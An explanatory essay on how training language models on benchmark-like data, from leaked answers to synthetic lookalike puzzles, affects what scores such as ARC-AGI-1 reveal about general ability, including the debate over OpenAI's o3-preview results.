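# Training AI on benchmark-like data: what the scores show about general skill

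## What a benchmark score is meant to show

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The designers usually publish some of the tasks with answers, called the training split, for developers to train on. They keep other tasks, called the held-out test, for scoring. A reported score of 75% normally means that the model solved 75% of the held-out tasks. Most readers take the score as a measure of a broader skill, such as programming or general reasoning.

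Suppose two models each solve 75% of the same hidden puzzles. One trained beforehand on several hundred published puzzles of the same kind, while the other had never seen one. Neither had seen the hidden puzzles or their answers, so there was no cheating in the ordinary sense. The two scores mean the same thing up to a point, and the theory behind benchmarks defines that point fairly exactly.

### The test as a sample

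Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat a benchmark as a measuring instrument, comparable to an intelligence test. They trace benchmarking to the late 1980s. By then DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, had funded many ambitious promises about machine translation and vision, and it needed a way to measure progress. It began to publish training data for narrow, concrete problems and to score the resulting systems on data their builders had not seen.

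The held-out tasks matter only as a sample. GSM8K, for example, is a benchmark of grade-school mathematics word problems. Nobody cares about those particular problems; they stand in for all the problems of that sort that somebody might have written. This larger population is the distribution from which the benchmark's tasks come. In symbols, for a model $f$ and $n$ test tasks, each with a question $x_i$ and a correct answer $y_i$, the measured error is

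$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

where $\ell$ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. A score of 75% is a measured error of 0.25. The quantity of interest is the expected error, $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$, which is the average over everything the distribution could produce. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together make the measured error a sound estimate of the expected one: the test tasks are independent of the model (so nobody trained on them), they are independent draws from a single distribution, and there are enough of them.

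The number of puzzles needed depends on how the score will be used. With 100 randomly drawn puzzles, a score of 75% has a margin of error of about plus or minus eight and a half points at 95% confidence. With 400 puzzles, the margin is about four points. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

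Only 17.1% of the benchmarks in that review used random sampling for any of their tasks. More often the designers wrote tasks by hand or reused an older dataset, so readers have to guess what population the tasks represent. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators and therefore uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on AIME problems would not predict how it handles larger numbers.

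If no test question has leaked, a high score on a held-out test rules out memorised answers, because a model that had only stored the published solutions would fail on tasks it had not seen. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, describes the hope behind hiding the test as having a "fresh sample". The sample can become less fresh if developers score many models on one test and keep whichever does best, because they slowly fit their choices to that test even though no model trains on it.

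Training on published puzzles breaks none of the three conditions, because the hidden puzzles stayed hidden. Each of the two models that scored 75% should therefore solve about three quarters of any further puzzles from the same source, and to that extent their scores mean the same thing. But the conditions don't cover tasks from other sources. Freiesleben and Zezulka require extra premises to infer from a benchmark score how a model will do on other benchmarks (which they call extrapolation) or whether it has an ability such as "image classification" or "reasoning" (conceptualization). Those premises need their own evidence, and the two models' histories might matter to it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), a thesis on this gap, opens with the complaint that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were synonymous with general capabilities.

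"The same source" can also be narrower than it sounds. ImageNet is a benchmark in which a model must name what a photograph shows. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built a second version by following the original recipe for collecting pictures, and well-known models did roughly 11% to 14% worse on it. The team attributed the drop to subtle differences in how they had gathered the images. The order of the models hardly changed, which Freiesleben and Zezulka take as a reason to trust rankings more than absolute scores. That is reassuring for ImageNet, where the competing models had typically trained on the benchmark's own training split, but less clearly so when only one of the models being compared has trained on benchmark-like data.

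### Where benchmark-like data can enter training

Developers build a language model in stages, and tasks resembling a benchmark can get in at any of them.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, much of it from the web. Published benchmark tasks are also on the web, so they can end up in the collection without anyone choosing to include them. *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater* (2023) notes that the collection may include the test questions, the wording of the test prompts, or related material such as the benchmark's training split.

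Many developers now add a stage after this, called mid-training, in which they train the model on smaller, better datasets focused on areas such as mathematics or code. *PRISM* (2026) reports that, across seven openly available models, adding science to a mid-training mixture of mathematics and code moved the average score by three to six points, whereas changing the mixture in the later reinforcement learning moved it by less than two. Developers can also make mid-training data from a benchmark's training split. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) started from the 7,473 training questions of GSM8K and produced up to 64 solutions for each, or as many as 478,000 worked answers. This is an accepted use of a training split, and it also exposes the model to a great deal of GSM8K-style work.

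Fine-tuning means training on examples of the behaviour the developer wants, typically a request paired with a good response. Puzzles published with their solutions already fit this format.

The next stage is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model attempts a task, a program checks the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. For *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a family of open models, the developers compared mathematical answers with known solutions and ran the model's code against test cases, rewarding the code only if it passed every test. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), the model received 256 prompts at each step and made 16 attempts per prompt. The algorithm then compared each attempt's reward with the average for the other attempts at the same prompt. The model learns nothing from this comparison if all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail,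 so the researchers kept only prompts with mixed results. They drew the prompts from 14 kinds of environment, including software engineering, and afterwards scored the models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software.

Reinforcement learning of this kind needs many tasks with automatic checks, and a benchmark is a collection of such tasks. So developers looking for training tasks will tend to end up with something that looks like a benchmark, whether or not they are trying to improve a score.

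Developers screen training data for copies of benchmark questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 benchmark questions to find shared passages, near-duplicates and paraphrases. This kind of screen is not meant to catch new tasks of the same type as the benchmark questions.

### The ARC-AGI-1 puzzles

Much of the argument over training on benchmark-like data has concerned the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1, which François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, introduced in 2019. Its puzzles somewhat resemble Raven's matrices, the pattern-completion items of a classic IQ test. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, about three on average, and the same rule turns the input grid into the output grid in every pair. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new input. Grids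 range from a single cell to 30 by 30, and cells come in ten colours. An answer counts only if its size and every cell are right.

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) use one of the easiest puzzles as an illustration in *PotARCin*. Its grids have three rows and three columns, and each row of the input contains one grey cell. In a version with red, yellow and green, the first pair might have grey cells at the right, middle and left, reading down, and an output with a green row, a yellow row and a red row. A solver might think that the top row always turns green. In the next pair, the grey cells are at the left, middle and left, and the output rows are red, yellow and red. The top row is now red, which rules out that guess. Both pairs fit another rule, in which a grey cell on the left turns its row red, one in the middle turns it yellow and one on the right turns it green. For a test input with grey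 cells at the right, left and middle, the answer is therefore green, red and yellow.

Even this puzzle's rule is not quite settled. Beger and colleagues describe a program that generates more examples of the puzzle. The program allows wider grids, splits each row into three regions and colours the row by region. The original pairs also fit that rule, though a solver would have little reason to think of it.

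Each ARC puzzle has its own rule, so stored answers to old puzzles should not help with new ones. The rules use only notions that small children have, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. Chollet (2019) chose this design in *On the Measure of Intelligence* because ordinary benchmarks let developers "buy" skill with unlimited training data. He distinguished between handling situations that are new to the system and handling situations that are new to both the system and its developer. ARC was meant to measure the second ability, which he called developer-aware generalization. He described an ideal test of it as a game "for which it is not possible to practice in advance".

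ARC came with 400 training puzzles. Chollet saw them mainly as a way for developers to check their systems, or as a mock test for people, though he acknowledged that they could also teach an algorithm the childhood notions. He did not expect practice on them to raise human scores, but said this would need to be tested. The rules allow developers to train on the puzzles, and ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the benchmark, describes the set as a playground "to train your system".

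The puzzles now fall into four sets:

| Set | Puzzles | Who can see them | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400, easier | Anyone | Learning the format and the basic notions |
| Public evaluation | 400, harder | Anyone | Developers' own checks |
| Semi-private | 100, harder | ARC Prize; the puzzles also pass through the servers of companies whose models it tests | Scoring commercial models |
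| Private | 100 | The competition's organisers | Scoring competition entries |

ARC Prize added the semi-private set in mid-2024. It is called "semi-private" because testing a commercial model means sending the puzzles to the company that runs it, which carries a small risk of a leak. A percentage on "ARC-AGI-1" means little unless the reader knows which set it came from. For example, Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* reports 44% on the public evaluation set for a small neural network trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. The network learned only from ARC puzzles, with the test answers hidden. Its score is fair and higher than those of many large language models, but it would be odd to conclude that its general abilities match or exceed theirs.

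### One score, two readings

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the third version of its benchmark, contains both ways of reading a high ARC-AGI-1 score. The foundation calls the results of OpenAI's o1 and o3 a breakthrough, the first sign of AI systems reasoning through unfamiliar problems, although o3 had reportedly trained on the public training puzzles. It also argues that the newest models have, on purpose or by accident, absorbed so many ARC-like puzzles that they hardly need to adapt to a new one. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning, in a loop that may run to millions of puzzles. Even if no hidden answers leak, hidden puzzles drawn from the same distribution as the public ones will each be similar to something the model has practised.

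The evidence offered for training on lookalike tasks is weak. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's number code for the colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta), which the prompt had not mentioned. This is good evidence that its training included ARC data. But the public puzzles had been online for years, so ordinary pretraining could have had the same effect without any lookalike tasks.

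Beger and colleagues tested whether a model that gives the right grid has understood the rule. They had five models write the rule as a program, spot pairs that broke it, invent a new example, repair a faulty one, and reason backwards from output to input. The share of puzzles on which a model completed all five tasks was 25 to 52 points below its ordinary score. Some of that drop is expected, since passing five tests is harder than passing one. But the puzzles came from the public training set, which favored the models.

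Someone who reads the score as a breakthrough will expect the model to cope with unfamiliar problems elsewhere, such as in a laboratory or a company's accounts. Someone who puts it down to test preparation will expect the model to do worse on tasks even slightly different from the coloured grids.

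## Kinds of preparation, from leaked answers to general practice

Saying that a model "trained on ARC" could mean that it saw the hidden answers, that it was trained on the 400 published puzzles, or that it was trained on a hundred thousand similar puzzles its developer generated. These cases should be judged differently. The table sorts the main kinds of preparation roughly by how closely they are tied to one test, closest first.

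| Preparation | What happens | Example with ARC |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked answers | The training data contain test questions and their answers | A hidden puzzle and its output grid turn up in the training text |
| Reworded questions | The training data contain altered versions of test questions, and learning to solve these is enough to solve the originals | A hidden puzzle turns up with its colours swapped |
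| Official training split | The model trains on tasks that the designers published for this purpose | The model trains on the 400 public training puzzles |
| Lookalike tasks | The model trains on new tasks that someone made to resemble the benchmark's | The model trains on 100,000 machine-made grid puzzles |
| Reinforcement learning on the same task type | The model attempts tasks of the benchmark's kind, and a program rewards correct answers | The model earns a reward for each correct grid |
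| Test-specific harness | Someone who knows the test writes software around the model, which itself stays the same | The software has the model try each guessed rule on the example pairs |
| Broad training | The model trains on other material that happens to help | The model trains on computer code and geometry |

The order is approximate. Most rows describe the content of the training data, but reinforcement learning is a method that developers can apply to any content, including leaked questions, and a harness involves no training. The survey *Benchmark Data Contamination of Large Language Models* (2024) also ranks exposure to complete questions with answers as the most severe kind of contamination, and adds that milder kinds, such as exposure to derived material, are harder to detect.

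### What each kind can do to a score

Even leaked answers do not guarantee a perfect score. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a small model fine-tuned on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of six entire benchmarks averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for a version trained on 15,000 ordinary examples. The model with the leaked data got 40% of the 2025 AIME problems right, although it had trained on all of them three times. Another version, trained on 1.2 million ordinary examples and no leaked data, scored higher than the model with the leak, averaging 61.2%.

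Reworded questions are harder to keep out of the training data. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) reports that models trained on rephrased test questions scored as well as GPT-4, one of the strongest models of the time, on three popular benchmarks. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched for such questions in the training data of Olmo 3, which its developers publish. One test question asked for a function to flatten nested lists, and the data contained a different-looking program that did the same job. They found at least one such match for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a programming-contest benchmark, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. The best standard filter removed 6.5% of the matches.

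A reworded question can also serve as practice for other questions. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on variants of half the questions in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about stories. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves, including the half for which the model had seen no variants. Its score on a related detective benchmark stayed at about 28%. The team calls this pattern shallow generalization, meaning that the gains reach unseen questions from the same benchmark but not related benchmarks. This result is weak evidence that nothing transferred, because random guessing would have scored about 24% on the detective questions. But in the same team's experiment with MBPP, accuracy on another programming benchmark rose from 55% to 67%.

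Developers can make lookalike tasks to give a model more practice than the fixed official training split allows. ARC-AGI-2, the harder second version of ARC, came out in 2025 with 1,000 public training puzzles. NVARC, the NVIDIA team that won the 2025 competition, fine-tuned a small language model on 104,539 puzzles, about 90% of them synthetic, according to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026). The model's vocabulary had only 16 symbols, for the ten colours and a few markers, so it could no longer write English. The preparation was so specific that readers are unlikely to mistake the result for general ability.

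The training of a more general model can include reinforcement learning on the same task type as a benchmark. *Nemotron RL ARC AGI v1*, an NVIDIA dataset, consists of puzzles for this purpose. The prompts name ARC-AGI, and the model must write a Python function that turns any input grid into the right output. Each entry includes the expected output, so a program can run the function and check its answer. Because the reward depends only on the result, the model might learn tricks that work only on grids, or habits that are useful elsewhere, such as testing a guess against every example.

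A harness, the software that runs a model, can raise a score without any change to the model. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes one by the company Poetiq that repeatedly refines a model's answers using feedback. It raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, and the cost per puzzle from 81 cents to 31 dollars. Poetiq reported similar gains with a model from Anthropic, so the harness wasn't tuned to one model. But Chollet and colleagues consider the harnesses they have seen so far domain-specific, so some of the skill behind the 54% belongs to the people who wrote the software.

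### Where to draw the line

*ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes two forms of overfitting on a benchmark of small, unfamiliar games. One, task-specific overfitting, means building knowledge of particular public games into a system, through training or a harness, and then scoring it on those same games. To demonstrate this, the foundation released a harness that replays recorded human moves and scores 100% on every public game.

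Domain-specific overfitting means tailoring a system to the benchmark as a whole. The developer might train it on many synthetic lookalike games, or write a harness containing strategies for games of this kind. Such a system could do well on hidden games without being any better at other work. The foundation tries to discount both forms on its official leaderboard. It wants the score to resemble that of a person who walks into a testing centre knowing nothing about the test. This standard allows broad training but rules out lookalike tasks, targeted reinforcement learning and test-specific harnesses.

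Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, are more permissive. They define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about the evaluation tasks at training time. They distinguish it from training on the test data and write that it "is not a malpractice". Some of their examples are quite indirect, such as the developers of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 choosing their mixtures of pretraining text partly by checking which mixtures produced better benchmark scores. Benchmarks can influence training in this way even if none of the chosen text looks like a test question. If this counts, almost every serious developer trains on the test task, which is why Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues treat the practice as acceptable or at least unavoidable.

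So the ARC Prize Foundation would call training on the same hundred thousand lookalike puzzles overfitting, while Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues would consider it acceptable. But both think that such training distorts comparisons. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose to correct for this by giving every model the same preparation. That would help someone who wants to know which model is better, but not the foundation, which wants to know how a model performs without preparation.

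Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, count earlier exposure as contamination only if it lets a model reach its score by some means other than the ability the developer claims. Training on lookalike grids would therefore be harmless if the developer claims skill at grid puzzles, but a problem if the developer claims general reasoning. This seems the most useful of the three approaches because it requires the developer to say which ability the score is meant to show. They also point out that a private test set protects only against direct leaks. To check whether a model relies on a familiar template, they suggest deciding before the test on changes that should not matter, such as new names and numbers, and then reporting the score with and without them.

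### How developers make lookalike tasks

Few developers would write a hundred thousand puzzles by hand, but *ARC-AGI-3* outlines a loop in which models do most of that work. The loop suits any benchmark whose answers a program can check.

1. **Generate.** A model invents new tasks or writes programs that produce them. For *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* (2026), a coding agent studied 609 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and wrote a generator for each, which can turn out more grids that follow the puzzle's rule.
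2. **Solve.** A model attempts each task and writes out its reasoning.
3. **Verify.** A program checks the answers, and the developer discards the failures. The coding agent in the same project also wrote a verifier for each of the 609 puzzles. People had to correct its work on 19 of them. Some of the apparent faults turned out to be mistakes in the official ARC examples.
4. **Train.** The model trains on the reasoning that led to correct answers. Some bad reasoning may get through, since a model can reach the right grid for the wrong reason.
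5. **Repeat.** The improved model can now solve some tasks that it failed before, and these provide material for another round.

To see why the number of tasks matters, suppose every puzzle's rule combined two operations from a list of 50, such as "mirror the shape" followed by "recolour the largest object". There would be 2,500 possible combinations, so a developer with 100,000 generated puzzles could show the model each one about 40 times. A hidden puzzle would then have new grids but a familiar rule, which the model could recognise instead of working it out from the example pairs.

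Coverage gets harder as the rules get longer. Rules with three operations would have 125,000 combinations, and 100,000 random puzzles would miss almost half of them. Real ARC rules do not come from a fixed list, so nobody can calculate their coverage this precisely.

NVIDIA describes its winning entry in much the same way. The team moved the complex reasoning into producing synthetic puzzles, so that the final models only had to recognise and adapt patterns. The entry also trained briefly on each hidden puzzle's examples during the test, and it scored 24% on the private set. For a small model, about a hundred thousand puzzles therefore fell far short of covering ARC-AGI-2. Large commercial models may have trained on many more, but Chollet and colleagues cannot tell how much this training raises their scores.

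### Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet illustrates the same worry with a simple lookup program. The program stores situations with the right responses, and when it meets a new situation, it copies the response from the most similar stored one. With enough stored situations, it could master any video game, but it would be no better at handling something really different than when it started.

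Chollet describes three degrees of generalization:

- **Local generalization** means handling new cases from a known distribution after seeing many examples of it. A program that sorts photographs of cats and dogs does this.
- **Broad generalization** means handling a wide category of tasks, including situations that the developers could not foresee. A household robot that could make coffee in any kitchen would qualify.
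- **Extreme generalization** means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything met before. In 2019, Chollet saw it only in humans and possibly some other animals.

Chollet designed ARC to test broad generalization, but a model that has practised on a dense sample of similar puzzles may need only local generalization to pass.

He also wanted ARC to test developer-aware generalization, the ability to handle situations that are new to both the system and its developer. He calls it system-centric generalization when the situations are new only to the system. If an engineer studies the public puzzles and writes a program of hand-made rules for solving them, every hidden puzzle is new to the program, but much of its success comes from the engineer's study. The same applies when a developer anticipates the kinds of puzzle on a test and generates thousands of them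 for training.

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In slightly simplified notation, his formula is

$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C \cdot \frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}}\right]$$

The average covers a chosen range of tasks, called the scope. For each task $T$, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and $\omega_T$ is the value the evaluator places on reaching that level. A curriculum $C$ is a course of training that brings the system to that level, and $p_C$ is its probability, so a system that succeeds only some of the time gets less credit.

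The main idea is in the fraction at the end. $GD$ is generalization difficulty, or how far the test goes beyond the training. $P$ is the system's priors, or what it has at the start that helps with the task. $E$ is its experience, or the relevant information it receives in training.

Chollet measures all three by the length of computer programs. Let $H(a)$ be the length of the shortest program that produces $a$, and $H(a \mid b)$ the length of the shortest program that produces $a$ when it can use $b$. Let $S$ be the shortest program that solves the test at the required level, $S_{\text{train}}$ the shortest program that does as well as possible in training, and $A_t$ the system after $t$ steps of training. Then

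$$GD = \frac{H(S \mid S_{\text{train}}, A_0)}{H(S)}, \qquad P = \frac{H(S) - H(S \mid A_0)}{H(S)}$$

$$E = \frac{1}{H(S)} \sum_t \left[H(S \mid A_t) - H(S \mid A_t, d_t)\right]$$

where $d_t$ is the data that the system receives at step $t$. $GD$ and $P$ lie between 0 and 1.

Chollet illustrates generalization difficulty with a small example. A system learns that −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if greater than zero". The test case is −0.1, which should be labeled "true", so the rule fails. Passing the test therefore takes more than the shortest rule that fits the training data. If that rule had worked on every test case, the generalization difficulty would have been zero.

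Only information that is relevant and new to the system counts as experience. If a system is given a hundred copies of a puzzle and understands it from the first, the rest add nothing to its experience, but all hundred count for a slower learner that needs them all.

Now take two models that reach the same score on ARC. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat the whole benchmark as one task, set $\omega_T\theta_T$ to 1, and assume that each model has a single course of training that certainly succeeds. The other numbers are invented too, since no general method can compute the length of a shortest program. Model A practises on the 400 public puzzles, with a generalization difficulty of 0.5, priors of 0.2 and experience of 0.3:

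$$I_A = \frac{0.5}{0.2 + 0.3} = 1$$

Model B starts with the same priors but practises on 100,000 lookalike puzzles, which raises its experience to 0.8:

$$I_B = \frac{0.5}{0.2 + 0.8} = 0.5$$

The scores are equal, but on this definition model B is half as intelligent. The real gap could be larger, because dense practice also makes the test more similar to the training. If that lowered model B's generalization difficulty to 0.25, its result would fall to 0.25. An evaluator could also treat each hidden puzzle as a separate task. The lookalike training would then count as priors, because it comes before the task begins, and priors are also in the denominator.

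### Objections to the definition

The formula can rank a more useful system below a less useful one. If model B practised on 100,000 insurance claims and then processed new ones correctly, an insurer would hardly mind how much practice it had needed. Spiesberger and colleagues raise a similar objection to their own work. Developers may bring all common tasks into the training data, and the usefulness of language models may show this is good enough.

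Chollet had largely conceded the point in 2019. He accepts performance as the right measure when the end goal is the task exactly as specified, and he calls adding data a fair strategy in that case. His definition is meant for systems that must handle situations nobody specified. This is reasonable, but it means a low value of $I$ is no reason to expect poor work on familiar tasks.

Other critics doubt that learning efficiency is the right quantity to measure. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that it is one sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it. Chollet does not claim more than that, since he says that many definitions may be valid and that his is meant to be useful for research. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) objects that the definition assumes a constant rate of learning. That seems mistaken, because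 the formula compares totals over a whole course of training, much as a car's average fuel consumption can be measured over a journey at varying speeds.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a more troubling objection to relying on ARC scores. Chollet's definition of intelligence covers a wide range of tasks, but ARC consists of one class of abstract puzzle, so it may only measure aptitude for those puzzles. Under Chollet's own guidelines, a good benchmark must have a demonstrated statistical link between success on it and success on real-world tasks. Establishing that link requires data on other tasks, however carefully the puzzles are made.

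### Three hard cases

A model may have learned how ARC writes its grids as numbers and how to lay out an answer without ever seeing a puzzle's rule. This knowledge may matter more than it seems. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote two benchmarks as multiple-choice questions with the same content, newer models gained a lead of 11 to 12 points over older ones at equal pretraining compute. They would count practice with the format as training on the test task, but it would hardly count as domain-specific overfitting, since a format is not a strategy for solving puzzles. Learning the format can make a model's score more accurate, because a model that misreads the instructions may fail puzzles it could have solved, but comparing models is unfair when only some of them have had the chance to learn it.

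A student who works through past exam papers is using something close to an official training split. This is a good way to learn the material for an exam on a fixed syllabus, but it is more of a problem for an intelligence test, whose designers assume that people have not practised. A student who does well after twenty past papers has probably learned something that applies beyond them, but this inference is much weaker for a model that has worked through a hundred thousand. Chollet similarly points out that nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it using more general abilities.

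The last case is a model trained on every puzzle book in print. The training looks broad because the developer never thought about ARC, but the books could contain many puzzles with ARC-like rules, or even a few of ARC's hidden puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* makes purpose part of its definition of domain-specific overfitting, which applies to systems built specifically for the benchmark. Chollet's formula takes no account of purpose, so any information in the books that helps with ARC counts as priors or experience.

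Training on material similar to a benchmark might also help less than one would expect. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on the training texts most similar to ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. Most of the close matches were much easier puzzles of the same general type. The model's accuracy on ZebraLogic fell from 37% to 23%. Olmo 3 had already trained by accident on about half of the benchmark's test questions, which complicates the comparison. But the team also found no real benefit from training on merely similar material for two other benchmarks, MuSR and MBPP.

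## OpenAI o3 and the ARC-AGI training set

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The announcement was a preview, as Goldman (2024) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s new o3 ‘reasoning’ models begin the ‘next phase’*, and customers could not use the model yet. ARC Prize now calls this version o3-preview to distinguish it from the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025. Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, presented the model's ARC-AGI-1 scores on the launch broadcast. Much of the argument since then has concerned 300 puzzles in the model's training data.

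### The December 2024 scores

ARC Prize tested o3-preview on the 100 semi-private puzzles with two budgets. The model scored 75.7% with six attempts at each puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies abstraction, writes that, as she understands it, the attempts were independent and the most common answer counted. She gives the cost as 20 dollars per puzzle for six attempts. For 1,024 attempts, the estimate is several thousand dollars per puzzle, or more than a million for the whole set.

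No earlier model had come close to o3's score. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) lists o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's previous reasoning model, at 18% on the same set, and the company's GPT-4o at 5%, with one attempt per puzzle. Chollet had long argued that ordinary language models could not adapt to new tasks, and he called o3 "a genuine breakthrough".

The higher score also passed the 85% threshold for the foundation's $600,000 grand prize. But o3 could not win, because entries had to run on the competition's own servers, without internet access and within a small computing budget. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected reactions to the launch in *o3, Oh My*, considered the excess computation the one definite catch and said it was debatable whether there was another.

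That debate began when ARC Prize marked o3-preview as "tuned" on its chart of the results. OpenAI had told ARC Prize that it trained the model on 75% of the public training set (300 of the 400 puzzles), but had not shared more details. Chollet added that ARC Prize had not yet tested a version without this training, so it did not know how much of the score came from the ARC data.

### What OpenAI and its critics said

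Altman raised the matter himself during the broadcast, but his sentence is hard to follow. In one transcription he says that OpenAI targets the benchmark and thinks highly of it, but then adds "we didn't go do specific", and the next word is inaudible. Another listener heard "specific work", followed by "this is just the general effort". Altman seems to have meant that OpenAI cared about ARC but had run no special project to beat it. That does not rule out training on the puzzles, although many viewers would not have realized this.

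OpenAI employees were clearer in the days that followed. One wrote that the model behind all the o3 results was "fully general", that the ARC puzzles were a tiny fraction of its training material, and that the company had done no further fine-tuning on ARC at the end. If so, "tuned" was misleading, since it suggests a version of o3 made specially for the test. But the employee did not say how the puzzles were used in training. They might have been a few pages of text among billions, or tasks that the model attempted repeatedly in reinforcement learning.

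A model can get a lot of practice on coloured-grid puzzles even if they make up a small fraction of its training. For example, a model that made 16 attempts at each of 300 puzzles, on each of 100 passes through the set, would make 480,000 attempts. That is less than half a percent of a training run with 100 million attempts.

Chollet did not think OpenAI had done anything wrong. He described o3-preview as "domain-adapted" to ARC and said that the public puzzles exist for this purpose. By his account, o3-preview had used the official training split, and he believed OpenAI had not generated synthetic ARC puzzles to raise the score.

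Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, accepted that the test was legitimate under its own rules. But in *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, he objects that the broadcast may have led an average listener to think the model had seen only a few sample items before the test, as a person would. Since it had trained on hundreds of public examples, he considers the result "NOT comparable to what humans require". He argues that the useful score would be the same model's without the ARC training, which nobody had measured. According to Marcus, Chollet publicly agreed.

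Marcus also objected that the charts OpenAI and Chollet had shown left out earlier systems, including one from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024), Akyürek and colleagues report a semi-private score of 47.5% for that system, about halfway between o1-preview and o3-preview. The best earlier entry on that set, by Jeremy Berman, had reached 53.6%. o3-preview therefore scored 58 points higher than o1-preview, but 22 points higher than the best earlier system built for ARC.

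Marcus is right that the broadcast should have mentioned the training. His comparison with people is harder to make precise. People who take ARC have usually not practised it, and the first two people to try the private set scored 97% and 98%, but they had also spent decades looking at objects. In the discussion under *ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated*, a post whose author later withdrew the word "cheated", one reader points out that people need practice or a demonstration before they do almost any valuable task well. No version of o3 could have had a human's preparation, but OpenAI could have measured how much training on the 300 puzzles added to its score.

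### The released o3

OpenAI released o3 to customers in April 2025, and ARC Prize tested it within days. The released model has settings for how long it reasons. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% on the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 at the low setting and 53% at the medium one. On ARC-AGI-2, it scored below 3% at both settings.

The medium score is slightly uncertain because the model returned answers for only 93 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. If it had solved all seven, it would have scored 60%. The high score is much less certain because the model returned only 37 answers. Of these, 82% were right, so its score on the full set could have been anywhere from about 30% to 93%. ARC Prize left this result off its leaderboard because the answers returned earliest were also more often correct.

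OpenAI said that it had not trained the released o3 directly on ARC-AGI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*, this covered even the public training set. The released o3 scored 53, about 23 points below o3-preview's 75.7, but the ARC data may not explain the whole difference, because OpenAI told ARC Prize of other changes too. The released o3 was a different model and, The Decoder reports, a smaller one. It could take images as input, while o3-preview handled only text. OpenAI had fine-tuned it for chat and other product uses. Customers could not get as much computation per question as o3-preview had used.

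Computation alone could account for a good part of the gap. Increasing the number of attempts from six to 1,024 raised o3-preview's score by 12 points, and moving from the low to the medium setting raised the released model's score by the same amount. Even on its smaller budget, o3-preview cost about $20 per puzzle, while the released o3 on medium cost $2.52 per puzzle on ARC-AGI-2. Price is a poor measure of computation, and the puzzles were different, but o3-preview clearly had a much larger budget.

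Suppose the effects add up, and image input and product tuning made no difference. If the smaller model lowered the score by 10 points and the reduced computation lowered it by 12, the ARC data would account for the remaining point. If they lowered it by 3 and 4 points, the ARC data would account for the remaining 16. Both breakdowns fit the published scores equally well.

There is also some doubt about how much each model was exposed to the puzzles. ARC Prize thinks the released o3 probably had some indirect exposure, because the puzzles had been online for years. In its April analysis, it wrote that o3-preview was trained on 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset", which would literally mean 750 of the 1,000 puzzles. But 300 is the better reading, because the December note is more specific and OpenAI's employees also spoke of the public training set.

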